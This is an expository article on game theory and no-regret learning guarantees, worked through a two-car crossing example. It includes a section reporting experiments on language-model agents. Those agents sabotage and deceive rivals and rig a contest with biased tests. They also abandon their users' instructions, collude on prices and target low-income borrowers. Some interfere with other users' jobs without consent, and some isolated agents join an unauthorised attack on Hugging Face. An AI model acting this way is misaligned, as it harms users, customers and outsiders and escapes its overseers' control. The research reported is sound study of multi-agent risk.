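# Formal guarantees about the joint outcomes of independently learning agents

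## Games, learning agents and what a guarantee states

Many systems contain several agents that each learn from their own experience, such as bidders in an advertising auction, programs that set prices, robots in a warehouse, or routers that forward packets, and the result depends on all of them together. A formal guarantee about joint outcomes is a proven mathematical statement about what such agents will or will not do as a group, for example "no two vehicles ever occupy the same place" or "total delay is at most a third above the lowest possible". The subject draws on game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on several parties, on the theory of machine learning, and on formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems.

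### Games and equilibria

The basic definitions come from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A finite game has a set of agents, each with a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the agents' actions. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of an agent's actions, and the agent draws its action at random with those probabilities. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent, and a guarantee about joint outcomes is a statement about profiles.

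A Nash equilibrium is a profile of independently chosen strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if agents may randomise. His proof constructs a continuous map on the space of profiles that shifts each agent's probabilities towards actions that would earn more than the agent's current payoff. A profile that the map leaves unchanged must be an equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that such a profile exists. The proof shows only that an equilibrium exists. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that agents that follow the map need not reach one.

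One can test for an equilibrium by checking that every action an agent plays with positive probability earns as much as the agent's best action. If an action earned less, the agent would gain by dropping it.

### The crossing game

Two cars arrive at a crossing, and each chooses Go or Yield without seeing the other's choice. If both go, they crash. The first number in each cell is car A's payoff, and the second is car B's.

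| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| A yields | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. (Go, Yield) is an equilibrium because A does best to go if B yields (7 against 6), and B does best to yield if A goes (2 against 0). By symmetry, (Yield, Go) is also an equilibrium. (Yield, Yield) has the highest total payoff, 12, but it is not an equilibrium because either car would gain by switching to Go.

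The remaining equilibrium is mixed. Suppose B goes with probability p. Then A expects 7(1 − p) from going and 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p from yielding. A will randomise only if these payoffs are equal, which happens at p = 1/3. The same calculation for B shows that A also goes with probability 1/3. Since the cars choose independently, both go in 1/9 of rounds, exactly one goes in 4/9, and both yield in 4/9.

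This profile is a Nash equilibrium, although the cars crash in one round out of nine. Each car earns 14/3, or about 4.67, per round, and neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Their total of 9.33 is slightly higher than the 9 at either crash-free equilibrium. Checking for equilibrium or adding up the payoffs would therefore not show that this outcome is unsafe.

A heavier penalty for crashing makes crashes rarer, but no finite penalty eliminates them. If the payoff for a crash is −c instead of 0, the same algebra gives p = 1/(3 + c). With c = 97, each car goes in one round out of a hundred, and the cars crash in one round out of ten thousand.

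Sensible agents cannot be relied on to avoid the mixed equilibrium. Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries. In the crossing game, the mixed equilibrium is the only one that does, because swapping the cars turns (Go, Yield) into (Yield, Go) and vice versa. Two cars with nothing to tell them apart therefore have no crash-free equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. A shared signal, such as a traffic light, would assign Go to one car and Yield to the other. Equilibria that rely on such a signal are called correlated equilibria.

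### Agents that learn

The agents considered here learn separately and do not start at an equilibrium. An independent learner updates its own strategy from its own rewards and observations, without a central trainer. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, list three advantages of independent learning: computation grows only linearly with the number of agents, nobody needs to know that number in advance, and engineers can often apply single-agent methods directly.

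The usual yardstick for such a learner is regret: how much more it would have earned, per round, by playing its best single action throughout. Write u(a, t) for the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, and a(t) for the action that the agent actually took. In the form that Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, uses, the regret after n rounds is

Regret(n) = (1/n) × [ max over a of Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(a(t), t) ],

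where both sums run over t = 1, …, n. A no-regret learner is one whose regret tends to zero whatever the others do.

Suppose B yields in eight of ten rounds at the crossing and goes in the other two. Always going would have earned A 8 × 7 = 56, and always yielding 8 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 52. If A yielded every time, its regret is (56 − 52)/10 = 0.4. If A went in exactly the eight rounds when B yielded, it earned 60 and its regret is −0.4, since the comparison is only with fixed actions. The formula also holds B's moves constant, even though B might have behaved differently towards a car that always went.

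At a real crossing, positions and speeds change from moment to moment. The standard model for this is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and joint action, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. At each step, all the agents see the state and act at once, and their joint action determines the rewards and the probability of each next state. An ordinary repeated game, like the crossing game, is a Markov game with a single state. If there is only one agent, the model becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

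### Why a single agent's guarantee does not carry over

The theory for a single learning agent is well developed. Q-learning, a widely used method, keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Zhang and colleagues recount that these estimates converge to the optimal values with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions and the step size meets suitable conditions.

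Each car could run the same method and treat the other cars as part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sets out exactly when this is sound. If all the other agents keep to fixed strategies that depend only on the current state, averaging over their actions gives the remaining agent a true Markov decision process. Its optimal strategy there is a best response to the others. Once the others learn too, the averages shift over time, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning no longer applies.

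The crossing game is a small example of this shift. While B goes in 20% of rounds, A earns 5.6 on average from going and 5.2 from yielding, so it learns to go. B then crashes more often and changes its own behaviour. If B starts going in 50% of rounds, perhaps because it is still experimenting, A earns only 3.5 from going and 4 from yielding. A's estimates, which were accurate when it made them, are now wrong. If A continues to go, its average payoff falls from 5.6 to 3.5 even though neither its own behaviour nor the payoff table has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this effect in general terms. In Markov games, according to *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026), the joint game can likewise stay fixed while the rewards and transitions that one agent experiences drift, and under smooth, bounded updates the drift grows with the other agents'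 learning rate.

Researchers call this non-stationarity or, as in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), the moving target problem. In an experiment on a small packet network in *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022), a router learning where to send its traffic converged faster and performed better when it learned alone than when one of its neighbours was learning at the same time. The single-agent theorem fails under non-stationarity, but separate theorems cover particular classes of game. Garrido-Merchán lists several of these classes, including potential games, in which one common function tracks every agent's gain from a change of strategy. The 2022 paper's conclusion that non-stationarity rules out any convergence guarantee is therefore too strong. Independent learners also often do well in practice without any theorem, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning*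 (2026) acknowledges, though it calls the method "useful but dangerous".

### Safety and liveness

Regret and equilibrium concern payoffs, but engineers usually care about events. Formal verification sorts requirements about events into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two cars being in the crossing at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every car getting through. The safety property is permanently violated as soon as two cars are in the crossing together. A violation of the liveness property can't be established from any finite record, because a car that has waited an hour may still get through in the next minute.

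Each requirement is easy to meet if the other is ignored. Two cars that always yield never crash, but neither gets across. Suppose that a car gets across only in a round when it goes and the other yields, and that the cars play the same equilibrium of the crossing game in every round. Under (Go, Yield) there are no crashes, but car B never gets across. Under the mixed equilibrium each car gets across in 2/9 of rounds, so both eventually get across with probability one, but the chance of at least one crash is 69% within ten rounds and 99.7% within fifty. None of the three equilibria meets both requirements when repeated in this way. Taking turns would meet both, but the cars need some way to agree on whose turn it is.

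### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

Guarantees about learning agents come from several fields and differ in what they promise. Four questions make them comparable.

1. What does it assume about the agents? Some guarantees protect a learner whatever the others do. Some hold only if all the agents run the same algorithm. Foster and colleagues explain why researchers resort to the stronger assumption: efficient no-regret algorithms against arbitrary opponents exist for games with a single state, but in Markov games the corresponding task is intractable. A guarantee that needs identical algorithms lapses at the crossing as soon as a human driver turns up.

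2. What does it assume about the environment? Follow the Leader, a simple rule that always plays whichever action has earned most so far, shows how much can hang on this. Hartline notes that the rule is optimal when each round's payoffs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. On a suitably hostile sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1, the same rule earns nothing while either fixed action earns about half a point per round, so its regret stays near 1/2 for ever. For physical systems the assumptions also include the accuracy of the sensors and of the model of motion.

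3. What property does it prove? It may be low regret, closeness to an equilibrium, a bound on total cost, or the absence of some event. A proof of one is seldom a proof of another. Two cars at the mixed equilibrium pass every test of individual gain, and they still crash in a ninth of rounds.

4. In what sense does the property hold, and when? It may hold in the limit, on average, in every round, or with some probability. Suppose that the cars crash in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The share of rounds with a crash tends to zero, and there are only 20 crashes in the first million rounds, yet the crashes never stop. Averages for each car can hide even more. If both cars go in odd rounds and yield in even ones, each goes half the time and they crash in half of all rounds. If they take turns, each also goes half the time and they never crash.

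Some guarantees cover the learning period, while others cover only the strategies produced at the end. V-learning, a method for Markov games, has the second kind. Its agents first learn independently, and a separate step then uses shared random bits to extract a weak kind of equilibrium. Foster and colleagues showed, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the strategies the agents play while learning do not in general give every agent vanishing regret. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but cars that learn on a public road need a guarantee that holds from the first round.

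## How agents that each pursue their own goal produce joint harm

Separate agents can produce a bad joint result in four main ways. Their goals may be incompatible, so each treats the others as obstacles. Their goals may be compatible, but their choices may still conflict. They may overload a shared resource. Or they may cooperate well but harm someone outside the group. Making each agent better at its own task helps with some of these problems and worsens others.

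The list adapts a taxonomy from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). In that taxonomy, agents miscoordinate when they have the same goal but fail to cooperate, conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate, and collude when they cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where they should compete. Conflict includes social dilemmas, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Overuse of a shared resource is a social dilemma, but it differs from open conflict because no agent has to act against another.

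Recent experiments show all four problems in language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads instructions, uses software tools and acts over many steps.

### Incompatible goals

The cars at the crossing have partly opposed interests, since each would rather go while the other yields. Agents' interests can also be completely opposed. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave three copies of one model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. No copy knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

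All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Others ended by passivity, when all but one gave up, or by truce, when all agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

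The newer models reached truces more often, but Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before negotiating, and Anthropic concludes that models that execute better are "not necessarily more coordinated" and can use force sooner. A truce can also leave some users without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which programming language to keep. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their own users' instructions. Each model interacted only with copies of itself, so the results do not cover mixed groups, such as Mythos 5 agents with Sonnet 4.6 agents.

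Serving each user better would not have prevented these fights, because the users' instructions contradicted one another. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with a different person does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. The agents that made peace in Anthropic's experiment recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent, and many asked for a human to step in.

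### Failed coordination

Suppose the two cars at the crossing belong to one firm, which earns 1 in each round when exactly one car goes and 0 otherwise, so the cars now have the same goal. If both run the same program and each independently goes with probability p, exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. To exceed that limit, the cars need something that distinguishes them, not better brakes or sensors. They could follow a rule that the car on the right goes first, or remember an earlier round in which exactly one of them went.

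Copies of one language model can make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment on a project to build a computer game, each agent could choose any name for its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. Eighteen of them chose exactly the same name, so two agents picked at random from the group would have matched at least 35% of the time.

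Such similarity also undermines any calculation that assumes the agents choose independently. At the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game, each car goes in a third of rounds, so the cars crash in a ninth of rounds if they choose independently, but would crash in a third if their random choices always matched. Under the heavier penalty, each car goes only once in a hundred rounds, and matching choices would raise the crash rate from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

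Communication can break the symmetry, but language-model agents often use it poorly. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities on 100 tasks in an online role-playing game. The agents could talk throughout, yet the best of four models completed only 52.0% of the tasks. Messages failed to get through, agents confused their roles, and teams lost track of their plans. Today's strongest models would probably do better, since the four tested were lighter or older.

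Anthropic also tested how well newer models pool information in groups of four agents. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice, while facts each known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

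More capable models therefore do better at some kinds of coordination, but agents can also score well without cooperating. In the full game-building experiment, Anthropic ran groups of up to 80 agents for 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes, many of which conflicted, and merged few of them into the shared version. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that shared files and still merged a high share of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief made little difference.

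### Overuse of a shared resource

Sensible individual choices can waste a shared resource. Suppose n agents send requests to one server, agent i at rate x(i), and let X be the sum of the rates. Congestion lowers the value of each request to 1 − X, so agent i earns x(i) × (1 − X). The agents' total earnings, X(1 − X), are highest at X = 1/2, where they equal 1/4.

An agent that maximizes only its own earnings sets its rate to half the capacity the others leave free. If all n agents do so, each ends up using 1/(n + 1) of the capacity, and together they earn 4n/(n + 1)² of the best possible total. Two agents earn 89% of that total, and ten agents earn only 33%.

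Making agents better at maximising their own payoffs does not help here, since each is already making its best reply to the others, and it can even do harm. Suppose ten agents follow the best joint plan, with a rate of 0.05 each. If one of them optimised for itself instead, it would raise its rate to 0.275, which would triple its own earnings but reduce the group's total earnings by a fifth.

In a much more extreme case, Anthropic researchers asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This result comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish how often such a collapse happens.

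Overload is more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because copies in the same situation tend to do the same thing at once. People competing for a slot might try different tactics or times. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, but notes that its success would depend on the model and the agents' instructions.

### Agreement at the expense of outsiders

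In some settings the harm comes from successful cooperation. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product, and twelve customers each buy one unit per round from the cheapest seller, paying up to 20. If all three sellers charge 20, each serves four customers and earns 40 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 wins all the customers and earns 108, but once the others match that price, each earns only 36. Further undercutting would push the price towards 10. Sellers that foresee this do better to keep the price at 20, and customers then pay 120 more per round than the sellers paid for the goods.

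Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a game of this type, known as Bertrand competition, and had each maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Banning private messages would therefore not have protected the customers. Much simpler learning programs that set prices raise the same concern, and researchers have devised audits to detect such collusion.

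Teams that share a goal can also harm outsiders. Researchers at Anthropic and the MATS research programme compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles, such as gathering information or projecting finances. In all 12 simulated tasks, the teams scored higher on the business objective and lower on ethics (Infobae, *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo*, 2026).

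In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it judged lending to them predatory, and it scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1. The team of agents targeted customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business results and 0.35 for ethics. The researchers attribute the difference to the division of labour. Specialised agents attended only to their own part of the task, and agents that gave no weight to ethics ignored messages from those that raised it or left them out of later conversations. The gap in ethics scores was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.

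A group of agents has also attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the attack and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised forum. Once agents on the forum had worked out how to carry out the attack, more than 90% of the 533 active agents joined in. The agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought helping the forum would be useful.

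More capable agents would make these harms worse unless their goals also gave weight to the outsiders. The bank case shows that testing agents individually is a poor safeguard. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* states more generally that a group may lack the safety properties of its individual members and have dangerous capabilities that none of them has alone.

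### One agent per user against one agent for everyone

When people delegate everyday tasks to separate agents, several of these problems can occur together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) measured the resulting harm to the group. They compared a single coordinator agent that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Agents could message each other in some teams but not in others. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models, usually with 20 episodes for each scenario and arrangement.

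The agents worked in four environments. In the first, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which language-model use is measured, and the budget could not cover all their jobs. In the second, programmers' agents tried to merge repairs into shared code before a release deadline. In the third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine visit. In the fourth, personal-assistant agents arranged shared food orders, restaurant reservations and trips.

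The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team with the most effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
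| Merging repairs | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | 97, 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3, 74.2 | 70.5, 65.3 | 95.3, 91.8 |

The personal assistants were judged on whether the final order or booking honoured one user's explicit request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as teams that could exchange messages. Teams that couldn't exchange messages rarely honoured it. In the token-budget environment, those teams reached 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

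The coordinator has every request in one place, which explains part of the gap. The clinic scenarios help separate this advantage from other causes. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents trailed their coordinator by 36 percentage points. When all the facts arrived in one call, the gap shrank to 4 points. For Opus 5, it shrank only from 14 points to 12. When Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient whose facts were scattered across calls, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases. Opus 5 teams did better when they could not send direct messages, although they could still read shared patient notes.

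Many agents did not compete for the token budget. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. Better individual performance would presumably have helped, since an agent that never acts does nothing for its own user. Other agents were too forceful. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. A system could therefore satisfy a guarantee about total value even though its agents behave in ways that the affected users would resent.

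The personal assistants often failed because of timing, as an agent could place an order or booking before reading the user's request. In the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request 94% to 99% of the time, but the request had entered the text the agent was working from only 47% to 67% of the time.

The fixes worked only where they addressed the cause of the failure. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams without a lead did worse at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. For the personal assistants, giving a lead sole control of the checkout did no better than rerunning the failed episodes. When the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73%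 of failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. At the clinic, the teams improved when every agent was told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call.

Programs scored all the outcomes from records of the agents' actions. However, a Claude model judged whether an agent had consented to interference, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark, MAMUBench, which leaves out the merging environment. Running the benchmark once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few researchers could afford enough runs to find rare failures.

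### From experiments to theorems

Repeated trials can estimate how often a failure occurs, but they cannot exclude it. If all 20 episodes of a scenario go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at a 95% confidence level. After 120 consecutive successes, that limit falls to 2.5%. Both figures assume that later episodes resemble the tested ones, and a new model or a differently worded instruction can break that assumption.

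Theorems about learning agents could give firmer assurances, but it is unclear whether they cover language-model agents. A language-model agent adapts within an episode because it reads the earlier messages and results before each action. Its weights, the numerical values learned in training, mostly stay fixed, so an agent that starts a new episode without a record of the last one returns to its old behaviour.

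The theorems apply to learning rules with stated properties, such as vanishing regret. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model has this property in every game. Some researchers have begun to test for low regret in particular games, but a finite test cannot show that regret vanishes in the limit.

The joint outcome also doesn't reliably show whether the agents meet the low-regret assumption. If every other agent is flooding a queue with requests, an agent's best fixed action may be to flood it too. The agents in Anthropic's overloaded system may therefore have had low regret even though the system rejected almost every request.

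## What no-regret learning guarantees about average behaviour

Some simple learning rules achieve vanishing regret whatever the other agents do. If every agent follows such a rule, the record of their joint play must satisfy a set of inequalities that limit how often any given joint action can occur. At the crossing, these inequalities limit how often the cars crash, but they allow more crashes than most people would accept.

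### The exponential weights rule

A learner must randomise to guarantee low regret. Hartline shows that an opponent who sets the payoffs can force high regret on any deterministic rule, including Follow the Leader, by predicting its next action. Exponential weights, also known as multiplicative weights or Hedge, avoids this by choosing actions at random, with higher probability on those that would have earned more so far.

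Suppose that there are k actions and that all payoffs lie between 0 and h. The learner picks a learning rate η and repeats four steps in every round:

1. Add up U(a), the total payoff that each action a would have earned so far.
2. Give each action the weight (1 + η)^(U(a)/h).
3. Draw an action with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Observe what every action would have earned in this round.

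At the crossing, h = 7. With η = 1, car A starts with equal weights and goes with probability 50%. If B yields in the first round, going would have earned 7 and yielding 6, so the weights become 2 for going and 1.81 for yielding, and A goes with probability 52%. If B goes in the second round, yielding would have earned 2 and going would have earned 0, so A's probability of going falls to 48%.

A high learning rate lets the learner find good actions quickly but also makes it overreact to misleading payoffs. The proven bound reflects both effects. The learner's expected total payoff is at least (1 − η) times that of the best fixed action, minus (h/η) × ln k. Since the best fixed action earns at most hn in n rounds, the two losses are at most ηhn and (h/η) × ln k. They are equal at η = √(ln k / n), which gives

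expected Regret(n) ≤ 2h √(ln k / n).

The proof for exponential weights is mostly algebra, but Hartline also analyses a related rule, Perturbed Follow the Leader, whose proof is easier to picture. This rule gives each action a random bonus at the start and then always plays the action with the highest total. The proof compares it with an imaginary learner that sees each round's payoffs before choosing and plays the action that leads once they are included. The imaginary learner earns at least as much as the best fixed action, because in every round it collects the new leader's whole payoff, and the leading total cannot rise by more than that. The real learner cannot see payoffs in advance, but the bonuses usually put one action so far ahead that a single round does not change the leader, so the two learners usually choose the same action. Larger bonuses make them agree more often but distort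 the totals more, which is the same trade-off as before.

For a car at the crossing, the exponential weights bound is 0.117 per round after 10,000 rounds, with η = 0.0083. The bound holds whatever the other car does, but it allows many crashes. Suppose B always goes. Car A then earns 2 more per round by yielding than by going, yet it still has a 9% probability of going after 1,000 rounds. On average, the cars crash about 290 times before A learns to yield.

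The rule also requires the payoffs that the untried actions would have earned. A learner that sees only its own payoff can estimate them. If it took an action with probability 10% and earned 3, it records 30 for that action and 0 for all the others, which is correct on average. It must keep trying every action occasionally to stop these estimates from becoming enormous. The best bound that Hartline reports for this method, called Exp3, is 2.63h √(k ln k / n), or 0.22 at the crossing after 10,000 rounds. With the exploration rate in Hartline's simpler analysis, each car goes with probability at least 2.6% in every round, however clearly it has learned to yield, so two such cars would crash on average at least six or seven times in 10,000 rounds from exploration alone.

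### From regret to equilibrium

Regret describes one agent's record. To describe the joint record, imagine a mediator that draws a joint action from a known distribution P and privately recommends to each agent its own part. P is a correlated equilibrium, a notion that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, if no agent gains by departing from any action recommended to it. For every agent, every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

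Σ over b of P(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0,

where b runs over the joint actions of the other agents and u is the agent's own payoff.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agent must decide before it hears the recommendation. It can follow whatever comes or commit to one fixed action a′, and committing must not pay:

Σ over a and b of P(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0.

If the left side can be as high as ε, P is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

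A traffic light that shows green to A in half of the rounds and to B in the other half is a correlated equilibrium of the crossing game. In every round the light recommends one of the two crash-free Nash equilibria, so neither car gains by disobeying. Each car earns 4.5 per round.

Learning agents have no mediator, but their history of play can take its place. Let P(a, b) be the share of the first n rounds in which an agent played a and the others played b. The agent's average payoff was Σ P(a, b) × u(a, b). If it had always played a′ against the same moves, it would have averaged Σ P(a, b) × u(a′, b). The second sum exceeds the first by at most the agent's regret. If every agent has regret at most ε, all the coarse inequalities hold with ε on the right, so P is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. Conversely, if P is a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent has positive regret.

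Only the record of play has to approach the set of these equilibria. The agents' current strategies may go on cycling for ever.

### How often the cars can crash

Let c be the share of rounds in which both cars go, a the share in which only A goes, b the share in which only B goes, and y the share in which both yield. If A switched to "always yield", it would gain 2 in each round when both went and lose 1 in each round when only A went, so A has no regret only if a ≥ 2c. If A switched to "always go", it would gain 1 in each round when both yielded and lose 2 in each round when only B went, so no regret also requires 2b ≥ y. The same reasoning for B gives b ≥ 2c and 2a ≥ y.

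We can now find the highest crash rate by linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Since a and b are each at least 2c and all the shares add up to 1, 5c is at most 1. Up to a fifth of all rounds can therefore be crashes without either car having any regret.

| Joint play | Both go | Only A goes | Only B goes | Both yield | Payoff per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
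| Traffic light | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4.67 |
| Most crashes without regret | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 3.6 |

Some no-regret learners do reach the worst case. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows how to construct no-regret learners that reach any given coarse correlated equilibrium. At the crossing, both cars would follow a fixed five-round schedule: crash once, let A go twice, then let B go twice. If either car departed from the schedule, the other would switch permanently to a standard rule such as exponential weights. Each car has vanishing regret against every opponent, but when the two meet each other they crash in one round out of five. The design is unrealistic, but it shows that vanishing regret alone cannot guarantee a crash rate below 1/5.

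A penalty for crashing lowers the limit on the crash rate. If the payoff from a crash is −L instead of 0, a player who always yielded would gain 2 + L in each round that would have been a crash, so a and b must each be at least (2 + L)c and the limit becomes 1/(5 + 2L). With L = 97, the limit is one crash in 199 rounds. The mixed equilibrium of the same game has one crash in 10,000 rounds, so an engineer who assumed Nash equilibrium would understate the maximum possible crash rate by a factor of about 50.

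The limit also takes time to apply. If each car's average regret is at most ε, then a and b need only be at least 2c − ε when L = 0, and crashes can occur in up to (1 + 2ε)/5 of rounds. For exponential weights after 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 25%. With a penalty, the formula becomes (1 + 2ε)/(5 + 2L), but ε also grows because the payoffs now span a range of 7 + L. For L = 97, the limit after 10,000 rounds is 2.2%, over four times its final value. No penalty, however large, can bring this guarantee below 2√(ln 2 / n), which is 1.7% after 10,000 rounds. Guaranteeing at most one crash per million rounds would require a penalty of at least 500,000 and almost three trillion rounds of learning. The cars may well crash less often than these limits allow, but the regret bound does not prove it.

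L measures only the cars' own losses from a crash. If every crash also injured a pedestrian but did not add to those losses, L would still be 0 and the limit would still be 1/5. For the guarantee to protect bystanders, someone has to reduce the agents' payoffs when they cause harm, for example through the reward function or liability.

### Where low regret is too weak

In the crossing game, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same because each agent has only two actions. With more actions they can differ widely. Hartline's example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for each player. Suppose two agents alternate between (Scissors, Paper) and (Paper, Scissors). Each wins half the time and averages 0. Always playing Rock would also average 0, while the ties would bring the average down to −3.5 for always playing Paper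 and −2.5 for always playing Scissors. Neither agent has any regret, although each plays Paper against Scissors in every second round and would win those rounds with Rock.

Agents with low regret can still play strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some other action in every circumstance. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) constructs a game in which agents without regret play only such actions. In a version of it, two agents each earn 1 if both choose plan A or both choose plan B, and each plan also has a wasteful variant that earns 0.4 less. If the agents alternate together between wasteful A and wasteful B, each earns 0.6 per round. An agent that always played the ordinary variant of one plan would match the other agent only half the time and earn 0.5, so neither agent has regret. Yet either could earn 0.4 more in every round by playing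 the ordinary variant of whichever plan it uses in that round.

Both examples are possible because regret compares the agent's play only with a single fixed action, so an agent that coordinates well can waste part of what it gains from coordination without incurring regret. Swap regret includes this waste. Each action's contribution is the extra amount the best substitute would have earned in the rounds where the agent played that action. Swap regret is the sum of these amounts divided by the total number of rounds. In the rock-paper-scissors example, replacing Paper with Rock turns a loss into a win in half of the rounds, so each agent's swap regret is 1.

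If every agent's swap regret vanishes, joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. To prove this, we apply the earlier proof to each action *a* separately, treating the rounds in which the agent played *a* as the rounds in which a mediator recommended *a*.

A method by Blum and Mansour, which Hartline sets out, turns any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. It runs k copies of the rule, one for each action, and each copy proposes a probability for every action. The method then finds probabilities p such that picking copy j with probability p(j) and following its proposal leads to each action a with probability p(a). Copy j receives the round's payoffs multiplied by p(j), so each round counts towards its regret in proportion to the probability of playing action j. Because copy j has low regret, no substitute for action j would have done much better. A refined version has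 swap regret of at most 2h √(k ln k / n), so it needs about k times as many rounds as exponential weights for the same bound.

Low swap regret also gives some protection against manipulation. Hartline describes a game in which an opponent plays one action for the first half of the rounds and another for the second half. Exponential weights chooses actions based on their total payoffs over the whole history, so the first half still affects its choices long after the switch. The opponent earns about 1 per round, but could earn at most 0 by committing openly to any strategy. Against a learner with vanishing swap regret, the opponent cannot beat this commitment payoff in the long run. But the commitment payoff can be high. A car that always goes earns close to 7 per round against any no-regret learner, since the learner's best reply is to yield.

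### Tighter limits for particular learners

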